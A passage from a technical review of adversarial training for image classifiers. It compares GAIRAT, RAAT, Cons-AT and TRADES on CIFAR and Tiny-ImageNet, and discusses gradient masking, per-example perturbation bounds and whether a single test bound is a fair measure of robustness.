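An attacker can choose the scale, so the relevant figure for each network is the lower of its two PGD figures. By that measure, GAIRAT goes from 7 points ahead of Mądry and colleagues' network to almost 3 points behind. Scaling the logits weakens the attack against the other two networks because very large logits mask the gradient.

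GAIRAT seems to have the opposite problem. It gives secure images very little weight, so training does less to move the logits of the correct and wrong classes far apart. An attack on the cross-entropy loss raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1, the most likely wrong class 0.8, and the other eight classes 0. That wrong class then gets only 22% of the attack's upward push, and the rest goes to classes that are unlikely to overtake the correct one. If all the logits are multiplied by ten, the most likely wrong class gets 99.7%. This is a likely mechanism for what Hitaj and colleagues observed, although they gave the more general explanation that reweighting causes a loss of useful gradients.

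More PGD steps don't help an attack that moves in a poor direction. Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 very small steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy, which gave a false impression of security. They suspected that the network trained only on CIFAR-10 would be vulnerable to AutoAttack, but did not test it. Fakorede and colleagues measured 42.29% accuracy under that attack, which supports this. The reweighting weakened the network's robustness, but some remained under every attack.

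### Cutting the perturbation for boundary examples only

The dispute leaves open whether boundary examples contribute to robustness at all. *Robust Alignment*, published in April 2026, tested this directly with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the baseline, the network trained with PGD at 8/255 for 100 epochs, but used only a clean loss on images it already misclassified. Every run used this rule, so it can't explain the differences between them, whereas it might explain those in Balaji and colleagues' comparison.

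The researchers attacked each correctly classified image with a bound of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual ε, and counted the image as a boundary example if the attack succeeded. They then cut the perturbation for boundary examples to either 0.8/255 or zero and kept 8/255 for the rest. In separate runs, they cut the perturbation for the other images instead.

Reducing the perturbation for boundary examples hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitably small perturbation raised standard accuracy. Reducing it for the other images greatly reduced robustness. Both results fit the uniform-bound view. A network that fails on an image at 0.8/255 is far from resisting attacks on it at 8/255, so training with the full perturbation may distort the decision boundary without protecting the image. The results also count against GAIRAT and MAIL, which give boundary examples the largest weights.

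The contrast between the two kinds of image is less informative because the groups may differ in size. Weakening the attack on most of a training set will reduce robustness whatever those images are like. Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) compared groups of equal size in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by a running average of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class under attack, then took the lowest and highest 30%. In the second half of TRADES training, they changed the weight β for one group at a time.

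Lowering β for the hard images raised standard accuracy more, and reduced robustness less, than lowering it for the easy ones. Raising β worked better on the easy images. Ge and colleagues then increased β steadily from the hardest image to the easiest and varied its range to trace a whole trade-off curve. The new curve lay above that of ordinary TRADES on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most studies of per-example bounds lack this kind of comparison. However, Ge and colleagues measured robustness with 20-step PGD, and their method varies the weight β while keeping the bound fixed.

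They ran AutoAttack only on models from one-step training, where they varied the size of each image's attack step. With GradAlign, which adds a penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting, varying the step raised CIFAR-10 standard accuracy from 75.96% to 76.50% and robust accuracy from 38.41% to 40.58%. On Tiny-ImageNet, standard accuracy rose from 35.54% to 53.36% and robust accuracy from 11.28% to 12.61%. However, the original runs all used a uniform step of 10/255, and a smaller uniform step might have produced much of the gain in standard accuracy.

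### From the experiment to a training method

*Robust Alignment* bases a method called RAAT on its finding. RAAT first applies the weak attack, at 0.8/255, to each image. If the network still classifies the image correctly, RAAT trains on the full 8/255 perturbation, the largest it uses. Otherwise it trains on the weak one, even if the network had already misclassified the unaltered image.

RAAT also attacks two randomly cropped or flipped versions of an image and blends the results. A consistency term penalises the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. As in Wang and Liu's method, the aim is to make the network's response change gradually as the perturbation grows. RAAT's developers believe that standard training teaches networks to ignore perturbations as noise, and that this causes part of the trade-off.

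The most useful comparison is with Cons-AT, which has a related consistency term but uses the same perturbation bound for every example. Each cell lists standard accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Data and network | PGD, fixed bound | Cons-AT, fixed bound | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.42% / 47.72% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
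| CIFAR-10, wide | 87.49% / 50.96% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, wide | 59.95% / 27.27% | 60.84% / 27.74% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.54% / 17.60% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, wide | 47.79% / 20.00% | 50.12% / 20.64% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

RAAT's robust accuracy is 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than PGD training's in every row, and its accuracy on unaltered images is usually higher too. Moving along a trade-off curve normally raises one accuracy and lowers the other, so this looks like an improvement in the trade-off itself. With ResNet-18, though, RAAT is never more than 0.3 points ahead of Cons-AT on either measure, which is about the variation between runs. The consistency term could therefore account for most of the gain. In the paper's ablation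 on CIFAR-10, the reduced perturbations and the consistency term each improved both accuracies when used alone.

The gain is also small compared with the loss it is meant to offset. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PGD training lowers standard accuracy by about 11 points, and RAAT recovers 0.8 of them. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger starting point, raised standard accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%.

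*Robust Alignment* ranks methods partly by the average of standard accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. A higher average may only mean that a method is at a better point on a trade-off curve that other methods could also reach. For the TRADES networks described earlier, increasing β from 0.1 to 2 raises the average from 58.9% to 66.7%, with PGD as the attack instead of AutoAttack.

The one-step, per-example method in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* had similar results. Its best checkpoints were 0.2 to 0.9 points higher in standard accuracy than those of TDAT, a one-step method with a fixed bound, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack. But FGSM-PGK, another one-step method with a fixed bound, reached 81.52% standard and 48.94% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.67% and 48.08% for the per-example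 method. These two methods could be at different points on much the same trade-off curve.

### Whether one test bound is fair

Nearly all these comparisons score robustness at 8/255. Supporters of per-example bounds can object that this test itself applies a uniform bound. Suppose a fixed-bound network has margins of 9/255 on each of three images, and an adaptive one has margins of 4/255, 12/255 and 16/255. At 8/255, the fixed-bound network scores 100% and the adaptive one 67%, because the adaptive network fails on the first image and its larger margins on the other two don't raise its score. At 10/255 the scores are 0% and 67%, and the adaptive network has the larger average margin.

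Results at other bounds give this objection some support. On CIFAR, Balaji and colleagues report that adaptive training did slightly worse than training with a fixed bound of 2/255 against small attacks, and better than every fixed-bound network against larger ones. Their adaptively trained wide CIFAR-10 network classified 83.13% of images correctly after ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur, 5.1 points more than the fixed-bound network. In Fakorede and colleagues' tests, margin weighting improved accuracy under PGD by 2.6 points at 6/255 and by 3.5 points at 12/255. None of these tests used AutoAttack.

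The argument for a common test bound is that it describes the attacker, while the training bound is the designer's choice. Someone who rejects a fixed ε for training can still accept that an attacker may change any image by 8/255. Testing each network within its own training bounds wouldn't work, because a network trained with a bound of zero for every image would have a robust accuracy equal to its standard accuracy, despite having no protection. The objection also doesn't apply to GAIRAT or MAIL, which train with the same bound for every image and still have lower robust accuracy than standard adversarial training at that bound.

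Testing every network with strong attacks at many shared bounds would answer most of the objection. The minimum-perturbation attacks that Scionis and colleagues use already produce the whole curve of accuracy against ε. If an adaptive network were more accurate at 4/255 and 12/255 but less accurate at 8/255, the better choice would depend on the attacks one expected.

Testing at more bounds would not help with images whose true class changes within the bound, where the test counts a correct answer as an error. A method that eases the demand on ambiguous images is the most likely to give that answer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that such images could make up about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, which is more than most of the differences between methods reported here. Excluding them would be fair to both approaches if people chose them without using the networks' own margins. MMA would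 probably still score lower, because nearly all of its 7.4-point deficit under AutoAttack would have to come from those images for the result to reverse.
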